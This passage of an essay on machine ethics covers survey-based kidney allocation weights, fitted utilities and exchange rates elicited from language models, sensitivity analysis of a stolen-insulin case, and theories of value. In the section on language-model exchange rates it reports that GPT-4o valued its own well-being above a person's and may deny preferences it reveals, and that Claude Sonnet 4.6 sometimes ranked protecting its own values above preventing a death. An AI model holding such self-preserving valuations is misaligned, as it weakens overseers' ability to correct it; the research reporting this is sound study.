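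Removing the cap might not put the youngest patients first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation*, which doesn't use the UK score, compares patients who had transplants with patients who didn't over a longer period. The gain in survival was 4.93 years at ages 18 to 29, 6.43 at 30 to 49, 6.30 at 50 to 69 and 3.67 at 70 and over. The youngest group gained less than the middle groups partly because they survived longer without a transplant. These figures also stop at a fixed horizon, and the patients who had transplants may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

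Survival without a transplant is hard to predict. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, about 70 per cent of people who join the UK's non-emergency list for a liver alone have a transplant within two years, so most of the evidence about survival beyond that point without one has to come from the minority who are still waiting.

### Asking the public about kidneys

Freedman and colleagues tried replacing the committee's weights with weights based on public opinion. They first asked 100 people which patient characteristics a kidney policy morally should and should not take into account. They kept the three most popular: age, behaviour that affects health, and general health. They described eight imaginary patients, who were either 30 or 70, had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission.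 Another 289 people saw all 28 pairs of these patients and chose who should get the kidney in each.

To turn the choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each patient i a score p such that

probability that people choose i over j = p(i) / (p(i) + p(j))

They set the top score at 1. The second column of numbers below is an alternative set that keeps the order but makes all the gaps small and equal.

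| Patient | Score from choices | Evenly spaced score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 0.003 | 0.993 |

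Scores of 1 and 0.236 mean that about 81 per cent of people would choose the first patient over the second. Freedman and colleagues point out that they don't mean saving the first is four times as important. If 99 people in 100 favoured a patient whose prospects were very slightly better, the scores would still differ by a factor of 99.

For this reason, the algorithm uses the scores only to break ties: it first finds the largest number of patients it can match, then uses the scores to choose among the matchings of that size. Without this restriction, a program that maximized the total score would give one kidney to the healthy young light drinker rather than seven kidneys to the other seven patients, because the seven lower scores total only about 0.48.

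In simulations covering five years, the ordinary algorithm matched about 62 per cent of patients of each type. The new one matched about the same share overall, but it matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Almost all of the difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types, such as those in which the patient had type O blood, since the other pairs usually found a match anyway.

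Switching to the evenly spaced scores made very little difference to who got a kidney. The size of the gaps between scores can matter even in a tie-break. Suppose the algorithm can help either the top and bottom patients in the table or the second and third. The first pair has the higher total under the original scores, 1.003 to 0.339, but the second pair has the higher total under the evenly spaced ones, 1.997 to 1.993. Such cases must have been rare in the simulations or largely cancelled out.

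Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using these weights in a real exchange. The people they recruited through an online work platform may not represent the public. The researchers also gave age as an example in the first survey's instructions, which probably helps explain why 80 of the 100 people named it as something that should count.

### Asking language models the same questions

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, put the same 28 comparisons to language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. All the models agreed with the human respondents about the top two patients and the bottom two, but differed in how they traded one characteristic against another. The respondents tended to put age first but sometimes chose a 70-year-old over a young heavy drinker with cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini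 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, as if one characteristic had strict priority over the others.

In a second set of cases, the patients also differed in how many family members depended on them. When everything else was equal, most people favoured the patient with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer.

Each model's answers were also much more consistent than those of people as a group. About 17 per cent of people's responses went against the majority choice, while 0.2 to 6 per cent of a model's responses went against its own majority choice. This consistency would be a problem when deriving weights from a model in the same way, because the sizes of Bradley-Terry scores depend on disagreement. If one patient wins every comparison, the best fit pushes the loser's score towards zero and shows only which patient ranks higher.

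When tossing a coin was an option, people used it fairly often and the models hardly ever did. Further training on human decisions helped somewhat. One model, Qwen-3-14B, went from predicting 58 per cent of people's choices to 77 per cent, about as good as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. The trained models also started tossing coins, but more than 60 per cent of their tosses came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had tossed a coin.

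### What people prefer and what is good

Even a model that predicted every human choice would show only what people prefer. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, argue that many designers treat such preferences as if they showed what is right. They call this the naturalistic fallacy, which means inferring how things ought to be from how they are, without a moral premise.

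The Moral Machine is a website that has collected over 30 million answers about whom a self-driving car should spare. Researchers assumed that the respondents were choosing as utilitarians, and inferred how much utility each assigned to saving, say, a young person rather than an old one. But utility in this sense only summarises preferences, which may come from prejudice, whereas a classical utilitarian wants to maximise something good in itself, such as happiness. If a culture places less value on members of an ethnic minority, the inferred utility of saving them will be lower. Designers can leave ethnicity out of the questions, but that is a moral choice, and the numbers will no longer describe the culture accurately.

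A desire theory of well-being doesn't close this gap. On that theory, what is good for a patient depends on the patient's own desires, whereas the kidney survey recorded which patient strangers would rather save. A public body might still use the survey because it thinks the public should have a say, but that doesn't show that the public's ranking is correct.

Asking experts may not help much either. Anderson and Anderson used ethicists' judgements to train a program. Discussing this work, Kim and colleagues argue that we can't tell whether the experts are reliable unless we already have valid principles to check them against, in which case we may as well use the principles. This seems too strict, because philosophers also check principles against judgements about particular cases, as when they object that act utilitarianism could permit killing one person to save five. Expert judgements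 can count as evidence without settling the matter, although they are weak evidence where the experts disagree.

Kim and colleagues would use observation more narrowly, to check whether an action meets the conditions set by a moral principle. If the principle requires a machine to promote happiness, for example, surveys or other data can help identify what makes people happy.

### Reading exchange rates off a language model

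The bell curves that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models' choices form a Thurstonian model, after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. With μ and σ² for the mean and variance of an outcome's curve, the probability that the language model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. A computer searches for the means and variances that best fit all the recorded choices. Doubling every μ and every σ leaves the predictions unchanged, so the scores have no natural unit.

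As with the kidney scores, the sizes of the gaps between scores come from inconsistency in the choices. If a language model always chose the same way, its choices would show only the order of the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues have some separate evidence about the sizes of the gaps, because they also asked about gambles. In larger models, the score fitted to a gamble was closer to the average score of its possible results, as one would expect if the sizes of the gaps were meaningful.

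To find exchange rates, they asked about different quantities of the same good, such as lives saved in a particular country, and fitted a curve to the scores:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here N is the quantity, and the fit chooses a and b separately for each good. The exchange rate between two goods comes from finding quantities with equal scores. If both curves have the same a, then

N₁ / N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁) / a)

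If a is 1 and the two values of b differ by 2.3, ten units of the first good are worth as much as one unit of the second. If a were 0.8, it would take nearly 18, so a modest error in the fit can change the exchange rate a lot.

For GPT-4o, the curves implied that roughly ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan. They also ranked GPT-4o's own well-being above a middle-class American's, and the well-being of other AI systems above some people's. When asked directly, GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

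The curves' logarithmic shape deserves as much attention as the differences between countries. On a logarithmic curve, going from one life saved to ten adds as much to the score as going from 100 to 1,000. Saving a 101st person adds about a seventieth of what saving a second adds. A total utilitarian would reject this scoring even if every country had the same curve.

The researchers also estimated a discount rate from the choices. They offered a choice between $1,000 now and another sum up to 60 months later. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens, much better than a curve with a constant yearly rate.

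Mazeika and colleagues propose replacing such values with those of a citizen assembly. In their test, they simulated the assembly with citizen profiles sampled from US census data. Using an assembly's values would make the scores more like survey weights, and Kim and colleagues' objection would apply to them too.

### The same question in a different task

Mazeika and colleagues varied the wording and language of their questions and found that the scores changed little. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, made a larger change by varying the task. They asked five models to make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also with no task specified. The models, which ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, made more than 1.2 million choices over two experiments.

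In one experiment, Llama 3.3 70B compared countries, for example on which has the more interesting culture. Changing the task significantly altered its choices in 37 per cent of comparisons, paraphrasing the question in 10 per cent, and changing the randomness of its output in 5 per cent.

The other experiment repeated Mazeika and colleagues' method with 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented in seven regions, sums of money, animals saved and changes to the AI itself. The broad order stayed nearly the same across tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 (1 would mean an identical order). But about 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and the changes were larger for human lives and animals than for world events such as nuclear war.

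The exchange rates between outcomes varied much more. Trhlik and colleagues set the score for "no change" to zero, divided one outcome's score by the other's for each pair, and compared the ratios across the five settings. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. An outcome worth two of another in one setting might be worth almost five of it in a different setting. The ratio between a human life and a large sum of money varied by a factor of 1.89 at the median.

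The figure of 2.47 is for the two most extreme of the five settings, and the typical shift between any two was 1.55. Dividing scores also exaggerates changes when an outcome is only slightly better or worse than no change. If its score falls from 0.2 to 0.1, every ratio that divides by that score doubles. This probably explains why the ratios for the most unstable 5 per cent of pairs varied by a factor of 38 or more. Because Mazeika and colleagues calculated their rates from curves, the study doesn't show how much GPT-4o's figure of ten to one would change.

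The order of particular outcomes can depend on the task. In six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to the AI's own values above preventing one death when it was writing a school essay. It did so in two regions for a video blog, and in none in the other settings. Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task and the small Llama model was the least, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more stable.

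Giving a model no task doesn't remove the problem. In the country experiment, all five models leaned further towards richer countries, relative to their own averages, when they had no task. An auditor who asks only bare questions is testing the model in another setting, probably not the one in which people will use it.

### Choices, effort and consistency

If the inferred scores reflected a language model's goals, one might expect it to work harder for high-scoring outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They fitted utilities to each model's choices, and these predicted 94 per cent of the choices they had held back. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. In each prompt, they told the model that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome, such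 as saving a number of people from terminal illness, if the work won a competition. Other language models judged the work without being told which outcome had been promised.

Work done for a high-scoring outcome won 51.2 per cent of its comparisons with work done for a low-scoring one, which is no better than chance. The models were capable of better work, since work done under a direct instruction to make an effort won 76.8 per cent of its comparisons. The promised outcomes also had some effect. When the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, the work won only 40.5 per cent of its comparisons with work for which the prompt named no outcome.

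This is good evidence against treating the scores as motives, at least in these seven models, which did not include the strongest available. It matters less for predicting verdicts, since a verdict is a choice and the scores do predict choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that the scores also predict some open-ended answers. When asked questions such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted score more than 60 per cent of the time.

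The models' moral reasoning may be less orderly than their choices. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave three small models four moral scenarios, with three versions of a question for each of three schools of thought. They translated the answers into formal logic and looked for contradictions between answers from the same school. The highest contradiction rate was 78 per cent (seven of nine pairs of answers), for duty-based questions about lying to a dying mother with dementia. The rate for utilitarian questions was about a fifth.

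Some of these contradictions are doubtful. In one version of a utilitarian case about library funding, helping small rural branches would produce a huge gain in utility. In another, spreading the money evenly would reduce total library use. A consistent utilitarian could approve of the first policy and reject the second, because the stated consequences differ. One of the contradictions about the mother pairs an answer that the right choice depends on motives and consequences with an answer that it depends on weighing honesty against harm. Many people would accept both. Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that translating the answers into logic can lose nuance, so the 78 per cent is better treated as a reason for further tests than as an estimate of how often language models contradict themselves.

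### What the inferred scores describe

The broad order of outcomes seems to describe the model, because it holds when the wording and task change and it predicts choices that the researchers held back for testing. The exchange rates reflect both the model and the method, because they depend on the task, the shape of the curve and sometimes the zero point. A builder who used them would have to say which setting they came from and why that setting was the right one. Survey weights may have the same weakness, since the kidney scores also come from only one way of asking the question.

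The fitted scores only record which outcome the model picks, so they don't amount to a theory of value, which would explain what makes one outcome better than another. None of the main theories of well-being gives any weight to nationality in itself. When people learn that GPT-4o's choices imply that one Japanese life is worth ten American lives, they conclude that something is wrong with GPT-4o rather than wonder whether Japanese lives are worth more. They can conclude this only because they already have a view about what lives are worth.

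## Testing whether a verdict survives other assumptions

A builder may not need to defend an exact score for a death. If every seriously proposed score leads to the same verdict, the choice among them doesn't matter in that case. Analysts check this with sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to a calculation and seeing how the result changes. They mostly use it on uncertain facts, such as building costs, but it also works on moral weights. It is especially useful when those weights come from a language model, because the model's exchange rates can more than double from one task to another.

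### The audit in order

1. List every value assumption behind the verdict, including the ones that nobody wrote down.
2. Find the switching value of each score while keeping the other scores fixed.
3. Vary the scores in pairs, because two changes that are harmless separately may reverse the verdict together.
4. Replace the theory of value, for example by counting years of life instead of lives.
5. Replace the decision rule, for example by comparing worst cases instead of averages.
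6. Report which changes reverse the verdict and how plausible each one is.

The first step, finding the assumptions, is the hardest to complete. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity auditing*, recommend "assumption hunting" because most assumptions in a model are implicit and its own makers may forget them. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, suggest three stages where value assumptions can enter. A machine evaluates which features of each option matter and how much, then assesses which options are permissible, and then picks one of those.

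The second step is standard practice in government. The UK government's guide to appraising spending proposals, the *Green Book* (2026), tells officials to calculate switching values for at least their preferred option. It suggests asking, for example, what value would make that option less attractive than another on the shortlist.

### The lost-insulin case

In the planning case that Kolker and colleagues use, Hal is a diabetic who can follow one of three policies. He can take Carla's insulin at once, wait two hours for his own delivery with a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour, or wait one hour and then steal hers if he is still alive.

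It helps to work out each person's risk of death before scoring the outcomes. If Hal steals at once, he and Carla each have a 0.15 chance of being the only one to die, and there is a 0.1 chance that both die, so each has a risk of 0.25. If he waits throughout, his risk is 0.6 in the first hour plus 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 in the second, or 0.84 in all. If he waits an hour and then steals, his risk is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7, and Carla's is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1.

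| Policy | Chance that Hal dies | Chance that Carla dies | Chance of a theft | Score with each death at −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal at once | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | −5 |
| Wait an hour, then steal | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.4 | −8 |
| Wait throughout | 0.84 | 0 | 0 | −8.4 |

Stealing at once has the highest score, but that verdict depends on at least six value assumptions:

- Only deaths are bad, so the theft scores zero.
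- Carla's death is exactly as bad as Hal's, even though Hal would be the cause of hers.
- Two deaths are exactly twice as bad as one.
- It doesn't matter how many years each of them would otherwise have lived.
- A quarter of a chance of death is a quarter as bad as a certain death.
- Hal should do whatever has the highest expected score.

### Finding the switching values

Let H be the badness of Hal's death, C the badness of Carla's, and T the badness of the theft itself. The scores are then:

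steal at once: −(0.25H + 0.25C + T)

wait an hour, then steal: −(0.7H + 0.1C + 0.4T)

wait throughout: −0.84H

Stealing at once therefore beats waiting throughout when

0.25C + T < 0.59H

If both deaths are assigned 10, the left side is 2.5 + T and the right side is 5.9, so waiting is the better option when T is more than 3.4. If the theft is assigned 0 and C can vary, waiting is the better option when 0.25C is more than 5.9. C must then be more than 23.6, which is more than 2.36 times the number assigned to Hal's death.

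The threshold of 3.4 depends on scoring each death at −10, and would rise to 34 if each death were scored at −100. Only the ratio between the two scores matters, so it is clearer to say that waiting is the better choice if the theft is more than 0.34 times as bad as a death. The 2.36 is already a ratio, so it would not change.

To test the third assumption, suppose that both people dying scores −B instead of −20. Stealing at once then scores −(1.5 + 1.5 + 0.1B), and waiting wins only if B is more than 54, which would make losing both people more than 5.4 times as bad as losing one.

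Factual estimates have switching values too. If Hal's risk of dying in each hour were below about 0.29 instead of 0.6, he would have a better than even chance of surviving both hours, and the verdict would switch to waiting with every moral score unchanged. A doctor could help estimate that risk, but medical knowledge would not help set the 2.36 figure.

A switching value is useful even when nobody knows the true value. The *Green Book* recommends a similar method for benefits that officials can't express in money. Officials work out how much the benefit would need to be worth for the proposal to break even, then explain whether past evidence makes that figure likely. An auditor can ask whether stealing insulin is at least a third as bad as a death, which is much easier than giving the theft an exact score. But past evidence helps less here, since records of earlier thefts don't show how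 bad a theft is.

### Varying two scores together

The verdict reverses if the theft itself is scored at −2 and Carla's death counts 1.6 times as much as Hal's, but neither change is enough alone. Stealing at once scores −7 with only the penalty for theft and −6.5 with only the extra weight on Carla's death, both above the −8.4 for waiting. With both changes, stealing at once scores −8.5, so waiting has the higher score.

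A shortcut for such cases is to add together how far each number has moved towards its switching value, as a percentage. The number for the theft has moved 2/3.4, or 59 per cent, of the way, and Carla's weight has moved 0.6/1.36, or 44 per cent, of the way from 1 to 2.36. The verdict reverses because the two percentages add up to more than 100.

The shortcut works when each score is added separately to the total, but fails when inputs are multiplied together. Suppose the theft itself again scores 0, but Carla's risk of dying is 0.4 instead of 0.25 and her death counts 1.5 times as much as Hal's. The risk has moved 44 per cent of the way to its switching value of 0.59, and the weight 37 per cent of the way to 2.36. These add up to only 81 per cent, but stealing at once now scores −(2.5 + 0.4 × 15) = −8.5, so waiting wins.

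*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) uses a cube to show why changing one input at a time misses most combinations. Each point in the cube is a combination of three inputs, and the centre is the analyst's best guess. Changing one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, where several inputs are extreme at once. All the points it reaches lie inside a sphere that just fits in the cube and fills about half of it. With ten inputs, the matching sphere fills only a quarter of one per cent of the space. Saltelli and colleagues consider one-at-a-time testing perfunctory unless the model is linear. The insulin formula is linear in H, C and T, so the separate effects do add up, but a report still has to add them. Listing 3.4 and 2.36 on separate lines, with no warning, would suggest that a theft cost of 2 and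 a weight of 1.6 were safe together.

### Dominance across scorings

An option dominates across a set of scorings if it wins under every one of them. It can do so even if it is worse than an alternative in some respects, which dominance in HERA's Pareto principle does not allow.

Suppose an auditor allows Carla's death anywhere from half to twice the weight of Hal's, and the theft a weight from 0 to 0.5. Raising either weight only makes stealing look worse, so the auditor need only test the two highest values together. They give 0.25 × 20 + 0.5 = 5.5, which is less than 5.9, so stealing at once dominates waiting across both ranges. If the theft's weight could be as high as 1, the sum would be 6 and stealing would no longer dominate.

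The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox* (2025) calls a policy decision robust when the preferred option is consistently the better choice despite the uncertainties. With moral weights, robustness is relative to the range of weights someone picked, unless the option is better for every possible weight. If Carla had left Hal a note telling him to help himself to a spare supply, there would be no theft and no risk to her. Taking the insulin would then have an expected harm of 0.25H, against 0.84H for waiting, and would be the better choice however bad Hal's death was.

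The policy of waiting an hour and then stealing never has the highest score. It beats waiting throughout only when 0.25C + T is less than 0.35H, and it beats stealing at once only when 0.25C + T is more than 0.75H. These conditions can't both be true. But the policy is safer for Hal than waiting throughout and safer for Carla than stealing at once, so neither alternative is better in every respect.

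Hal could do better than this policy by tossing a weighted coin. If he stole at once with probability 0.4 and otherwise waited throughout, Carla's risk would still be 0.1 and the chance of a theft would still be 0.4, but his own risk would fall from 0.7 to 0.604. Kolker and colleagues exclude such coin tosses, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. Their planner would keep the original policy, because it discards a policy only when another single policy is at least as good on every consideration and better on at least one.

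### Other theories of value

Counting years of life makes the weights depend on age. If Carla has 50 years left and Hal has 20, her death counts 2.5 times as much as his, which is just enough to make waiting the better choice. On a desire theory, T depends on Carla's wishes. It could be zero if she would want Hal to take the insulin, or large if she strongly wants nobody to enter her house.

Kolker and colleagues varied whose well-being came first in a fuller simulation of the case, where Hal chooses again every ten minutes and may be caught. The planner had Hal steal the insulin both when his and Carla's well-being had equal priority and when his came first. Putting Carla's first reversed the verdict, because then no benefit to Hal could justify any risk to her.

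### Other decision rules

A rule that picks the option most likely to keep everyone alive also favours stealing at once, which has a 0.6 chance of doing so, compared with 0.24 for stealing later and 0.16 for waiting throughout. A rule that compares worst cases favours waiting throughout, because the worst outcome is then Hal's own death, at −10, whereas if he steals both could die, which scores −20. Since this rule ignores probabilities, it would still favour waiting if the chance of both dying were one in a million.

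A third kind of rule limits the risk to bystanders. Suppose Hal may not expose Carla to more than a 0.1 chance of death, but within that limit should do his best to survive. If he can't toss coins to decide what to do, he should wait an hour and steal if he is still alive. No values of H, C and T produce that verdict, so an auditor who varied only the scores would miss it.

A finite penalty for stealing can always be outweighed if deaths score badly enough, but an absolute ban cannot. If the theft scored −1,000, waiting would score better than stealing with deaths at −10, but stealing would score better with deaths at −3,000, because 0.34 × 3,000 = 1,020, which is more than the penalty. In Kolker and colleagues' version of the ban, any chance of breaking the law makes a policy wrong, so Hal would have to wait however badly deaths scored, and he could not plan to steal after an hour either.

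So no change to the death scores would lift the ban. Kolker and colleagues also tried changing the ban itself to permit stealing with compensation, and their planner then had Hal leave as much money as he could.

The planner, which used hypothetical retrospection to combine moral theories, still chose stealing when the researchers gave the absolute ban the same priority as Hal's and Carla's well-being. This doesn't show that the verdict withstands an absolute ban, because a ban that other considerations can outweigh is not absolute. In the simpler two-hour case, the researchers note that ranking the ban above utilitarianism makes waiting the preferred policy.

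Baum and Slavkovik show that changing only the decision rule can change the verdict. In their example, a program must decide whether to censor a famous war photograph of a naked child. Leaving the picture up has two points in its favour, public access and historical importance, and one against it, the exposure of the child. Censoring it has one point in its favour, protecting children, and one against it, suppressing a historical document. Only leaving it up is permissible if an option needs at least two favourable points, but neither option is permissible if a single unfavourable point rules an option out.

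### What to report

The UK government's *AQuA Book*, its guidance on checking analysis, suggests that an analysis should come with a log of its assumptions. For each one, the log gives the source, who is responsible for it, how reliable it is, and any sensitivity tests. The guidance also suggests describing what the analysis can and can't be used for. For the insulin case, the main results might look like this:

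| Change to the original scoring | When waiting wins | How plausible the change is |
|---|---|---|
| The theft is bad in itself | It is more than 0.34 times as bad as a death | Hard to defend for insulin that Hal could replace after his delivery |
| Carla's death counts for more | It counts more than 2.36 times as much as Hal's | Easy to defend for anyone who thinks causing a death is far worse than failing to prevent one |
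| Losing both is worse than two separate deaths | It is more than 5.4 times as bad as one death | Hard to defend when the case involves only two people |
| Years of life replace lives | Carla has more than 2.36 times as many years left as Hal | Depends on their ages, once someone accepts years as the unit |
| Only the worst case matters | Always | Hard to defend, because it ignores how unlikely the worst case is |
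| Stealing is absolutely forbidden | Always | Hard to defend when a life is at stake, but no death score can refute it |

The verdict is therefore fairly robust to disagreement about property but much less so to disagreement about causing death, so someone defending the theft should focus on the second question. An auditor who reported only how many tests stealing passed, such as "four out of six", would hide this difference, because the number of tests in each group depends on how the auditor divided them up.

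The report should also avoid false precision. If Carla's risk were 0.2 instead of 0.25, the switching value would rise from 2.36 to 2.95. The probabilities in the example are made-up round numbers, so "between two and three times" is about as exact as the report should be. The European Commission warns against giving a false impression of confidence through "quantification at all costs".

### Who chooses the range

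To test many inputs at once, the European Commission recommends assigning a probability distribution to each uncertain input and running the model many times on values drawn from those distributions. In the insulin case, the result depends heavily on the ranges the auditor chooses. Suppose Carla's weight is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, and the amount subtracted for the theft anywhere from 0 to 2. Stealing at once then comes out best in about 92 per cent of combinations. With ranges of 0.5 to 3 and 0 to 5, it comes out best in about 35 per cent.

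Both pairs of ranges look reasonable. The European Commission suggests basing distributions on experiments, estimates, physical limits and expert opinion, but no experiment or physical limit shows how much worse it is to cause a death than to let one happen. The 92 per cent is the share of the auditor's chosen region in which stealing comes out as right, not the probability that stealing is right.

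An auditor may also have a reason to prefer one result. Saltelli and colleagues describe analysts who "massage" the uncertainty in their inputs to get a more convenient answer. Lo Piano and colleagues add that people can exaggerate uncertainty as well as hide it, for example to undermine a regulator's findings. A builder who wants approval might test narrow ranges, and an opponent might test absurdly wide ones. It would help to fix the ranges before anyone sees the verdict and to let the people affected propose some of them. Carla, for example, would probably propose a higher weight for her death than Hal would.

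### Assumptions that every version shares

A verdict can stay the same in every test because every test contains the same mistake. In *A Pragmatic Framework for Bayesian Utility Magnitude-Based Decisions*, Hopkins (2025) gives a small treatment effect 1 point, a moderate one 3, a large one 5, and so on up to 9. Users must test how the decision changes when they vary their subjective inputs, such as the values they give to side effects and costs. The equal steps between sizes of effect are a "foundational axiom" of the framework, and Hopkins acknowledges that they lack empirical validation. If a moderate effect is worth ten small ones, varying the value given to side effects won't reveal that the scale is wrong.

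An auditor can also easily forget to test the list of options. The UK government's *Use of MCDA in options appraisal of economic cases*, a guide to scoring options on several criteria, puts sensitivity analysis last, after the analyst has scored the options and weighted the criteria. An auditor who starts at that step tests only the options that someone has already chosen to score.

Every scoring of the two-hour insulin case above compares the same three policies, so varying the scores can't reveal a better policy that was left out. Suppose Hal could also call an ambulance, which would leave him with a 0.2 chance of dying and Carla with none. The expected loss would be 0.2H, compared with 0.25H + 0.25C + T for stealing at once. Calling the ambulance would beat all three policies for any positive H and any nonnegative C and T, and it would satisfy the absolute ban.

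## How consequentialists answer disagreement about value

In Hal's case, calling the ambulance is the best option under every scoring, but few cases have such an option. When there isn't one, sensitivity analysis can only show that the verdict depends on a theory of value. Consequentialists have known about this problem since Bentham. Some have tried to settle which theory is right, while others have looked for ways to act without settling it.

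A small example makes consequentialists' answers easier to compare. Suppose a care home can pay for one weekly event, and a program has scored four options by how much pleasure the residents would get and how much they would learn.

| Event | Pleasure | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Bingo | 9 | 1 |
| Quiz | 6 | 5 |
| History class | 4 | 8 |
| Lecture | 1 | 9 |

Someone who values only pleasure will choose bingo, but someone who values a unit of learning as much as a unit of pleasure will choose the history class, which totals 12.

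### Leaving the question open

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore disagreed with Bentham about what is good but agreed that the right act is whichever one produces the most good. Many consequentialists conclude that their view is only about which acts are right. If a critic proves that learning is good in itself, Bentham's theory of value is false, but his theory of right action may still be true.

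Consequentialists can revise their theory of value without giving up the view that outcomes determine which acts are right. For example, traditional utilitarianism has trouble explaining what is wrong with an unjust distribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a consequentialist can solve this problem by adopting a broader view of what makes outcomes good, as Amartya Sen did in 1982.

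The obvious objection is that this gives the care home no guidance. It doesn't even rule out the lecture, which is the best event for anyone who values only learning. Nor does it rule out reasons such as the manager's promise to hire the history teacher. A promise is not a consequence, but philosophers who consequentialise other theories count a broken promise as part of the outcome, so the manager can still appeal to it. The home is left with little more than advice for easy cases. If a better quiz cost the same as the ordinary one and scored 7 and 6, the home should prefer it, provided nobody ranks the outcomes by something unrelated, such as the number of goats in Texas.

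A consequentialist who stays neutral about what is valuable can reply that expected value theory doesn't specify what people should want either, and people still find it useful. That seems right as a defence of consequentialism against rival philosophical theories. It is less help to someone building a machine that makes moral judgments, because the program can't run until outcomes have been assigned values. If the builder stays neutral, whoever enters those numbers will decide what counts as valuable.

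### Arguing for one theory

Bentham thought that pleasure was the only thing good in itself, and that the game of push-pin was worth as much as music and poetry if it gave as much pleasure. By that standard, the home should choose bingo. John Stuart Mill agreed that only happiness was good in itself but thought some pleasures were higher than others. He considered one pleasure higher than another if people who knew both would not give it up for any quantity of the other. If residents who had tried both events felt that way about the history class, the home should choose the class by Mill's test.

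Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) gives the most careful of the classical arguments. Sidgwick thought that, on reflection, we would judge knowledge or beauty worthless if it never made any difference to a conscious being. He also argued that anyone who believes in several ultimate goods needs a way to compare them, and he could find no common measure except happiness.

Moore replied by imagining two worlds that nobody will ever see, one beautiful and the other a heap of filth. He thought it would still be better for the beautiful one to exist. Many people don't share that reaction. His better reply was that even if nothing has value without consciousness, pleasure might not be the only valuable thing in consciousness. He ranked personal affection and the enjoyment of beautiful things highest among goods. Both involve consciousness, and he thought neither was valuable just for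 the pleasure in it.

People who believe in a single basic value also ask what, other than a deeper value, could explain why pleasure and knowledge are both good. Pluralists answer that every theory leaves something unexplained, and that two basic values are no more mysterious than one.

Plant, McGuire and colleagues (2025) argue for happiness in *Giving to others*, a chapter about choosing charities. They ask donors to imagine that a gift made nobody happier and relieved no suffering. They suggest that donors who would be disappointed believe happiness is what ultimately matters. But someone who values both happiness and knowledge could be disappointed too, so the test gives no reason to think that only happiness matters.

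The best-known argument against hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974. The machine would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank with electrodes in your brain. If only experiences matter, you should plug in for life, but most people say they wouldn't. Hedonists reply that people may be afraid the machine will break, feel they have duties outside it, or prefer the life they are used to. Some evidence supports the last explanation, since people are more willing to stay in the machine when a researcher asks them to imagine they are already in it.

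A newer version of the case avoids these replies. One woman lives a happy and accomplished life. A second woman, who has been in a tank since birth, then experiences a recording of everything the first woman experienced, with a little extra pleasure at the end. A hedonist has to say that the second woman had the better life. The philosopher Roger Crisp advises hedonists to treat our reluctance to accept this conclusion as useful rather than accurate. People who value friends and achievements for their own sake throw themselves into them and get more pleasure than people who pursue pleasure directly. So we might well resist the conclusion even if hedonism were true. But we would also resist it if hedonism were false, so Crisp's reply answers the objection without giving us a reason to accept hedonism.

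Desire theorists can explain the case easily, since the first woman wanted real friends and had them. But they have trouble with defective desires. *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, a working paper on theories of well-being, discusses a case of Parfit's in which someone injects you with an addictive drug. Every morning you wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which you always have available. Neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful. If that desire has a strength of 10, you gain 3,650 points a year on a theory that adds up satisfied desires, but it is hard to believe that you are better off.

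Parfit's remedy was to count only global desires, which are about one's life as a whole. Most people don't want to be addicts, so on this version the drug makes their lives worse. This remedy doesn't help with the man John Rawls imagined, who wants nothing more than to count blades of grass, because he may want this as a plan for his whole life. Some desire theorists accept that counting grass is then best for him.

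An objective list can exclude grass-counting, but it may count things as good for people who don't care about them. A hermit might deny that friends would do him any good, and it seems odd to insist that they would. One response is a hybrid theory, on which a good thing benefits you only if you appreciate it. A program using this theory would multiply each good's score by how much the person appreciates it, instead of just adding up the scores. If friendship scores 5 and the hermit's appreciation of it is 0, he gets 0 instead of the 5 the plain list would give him.

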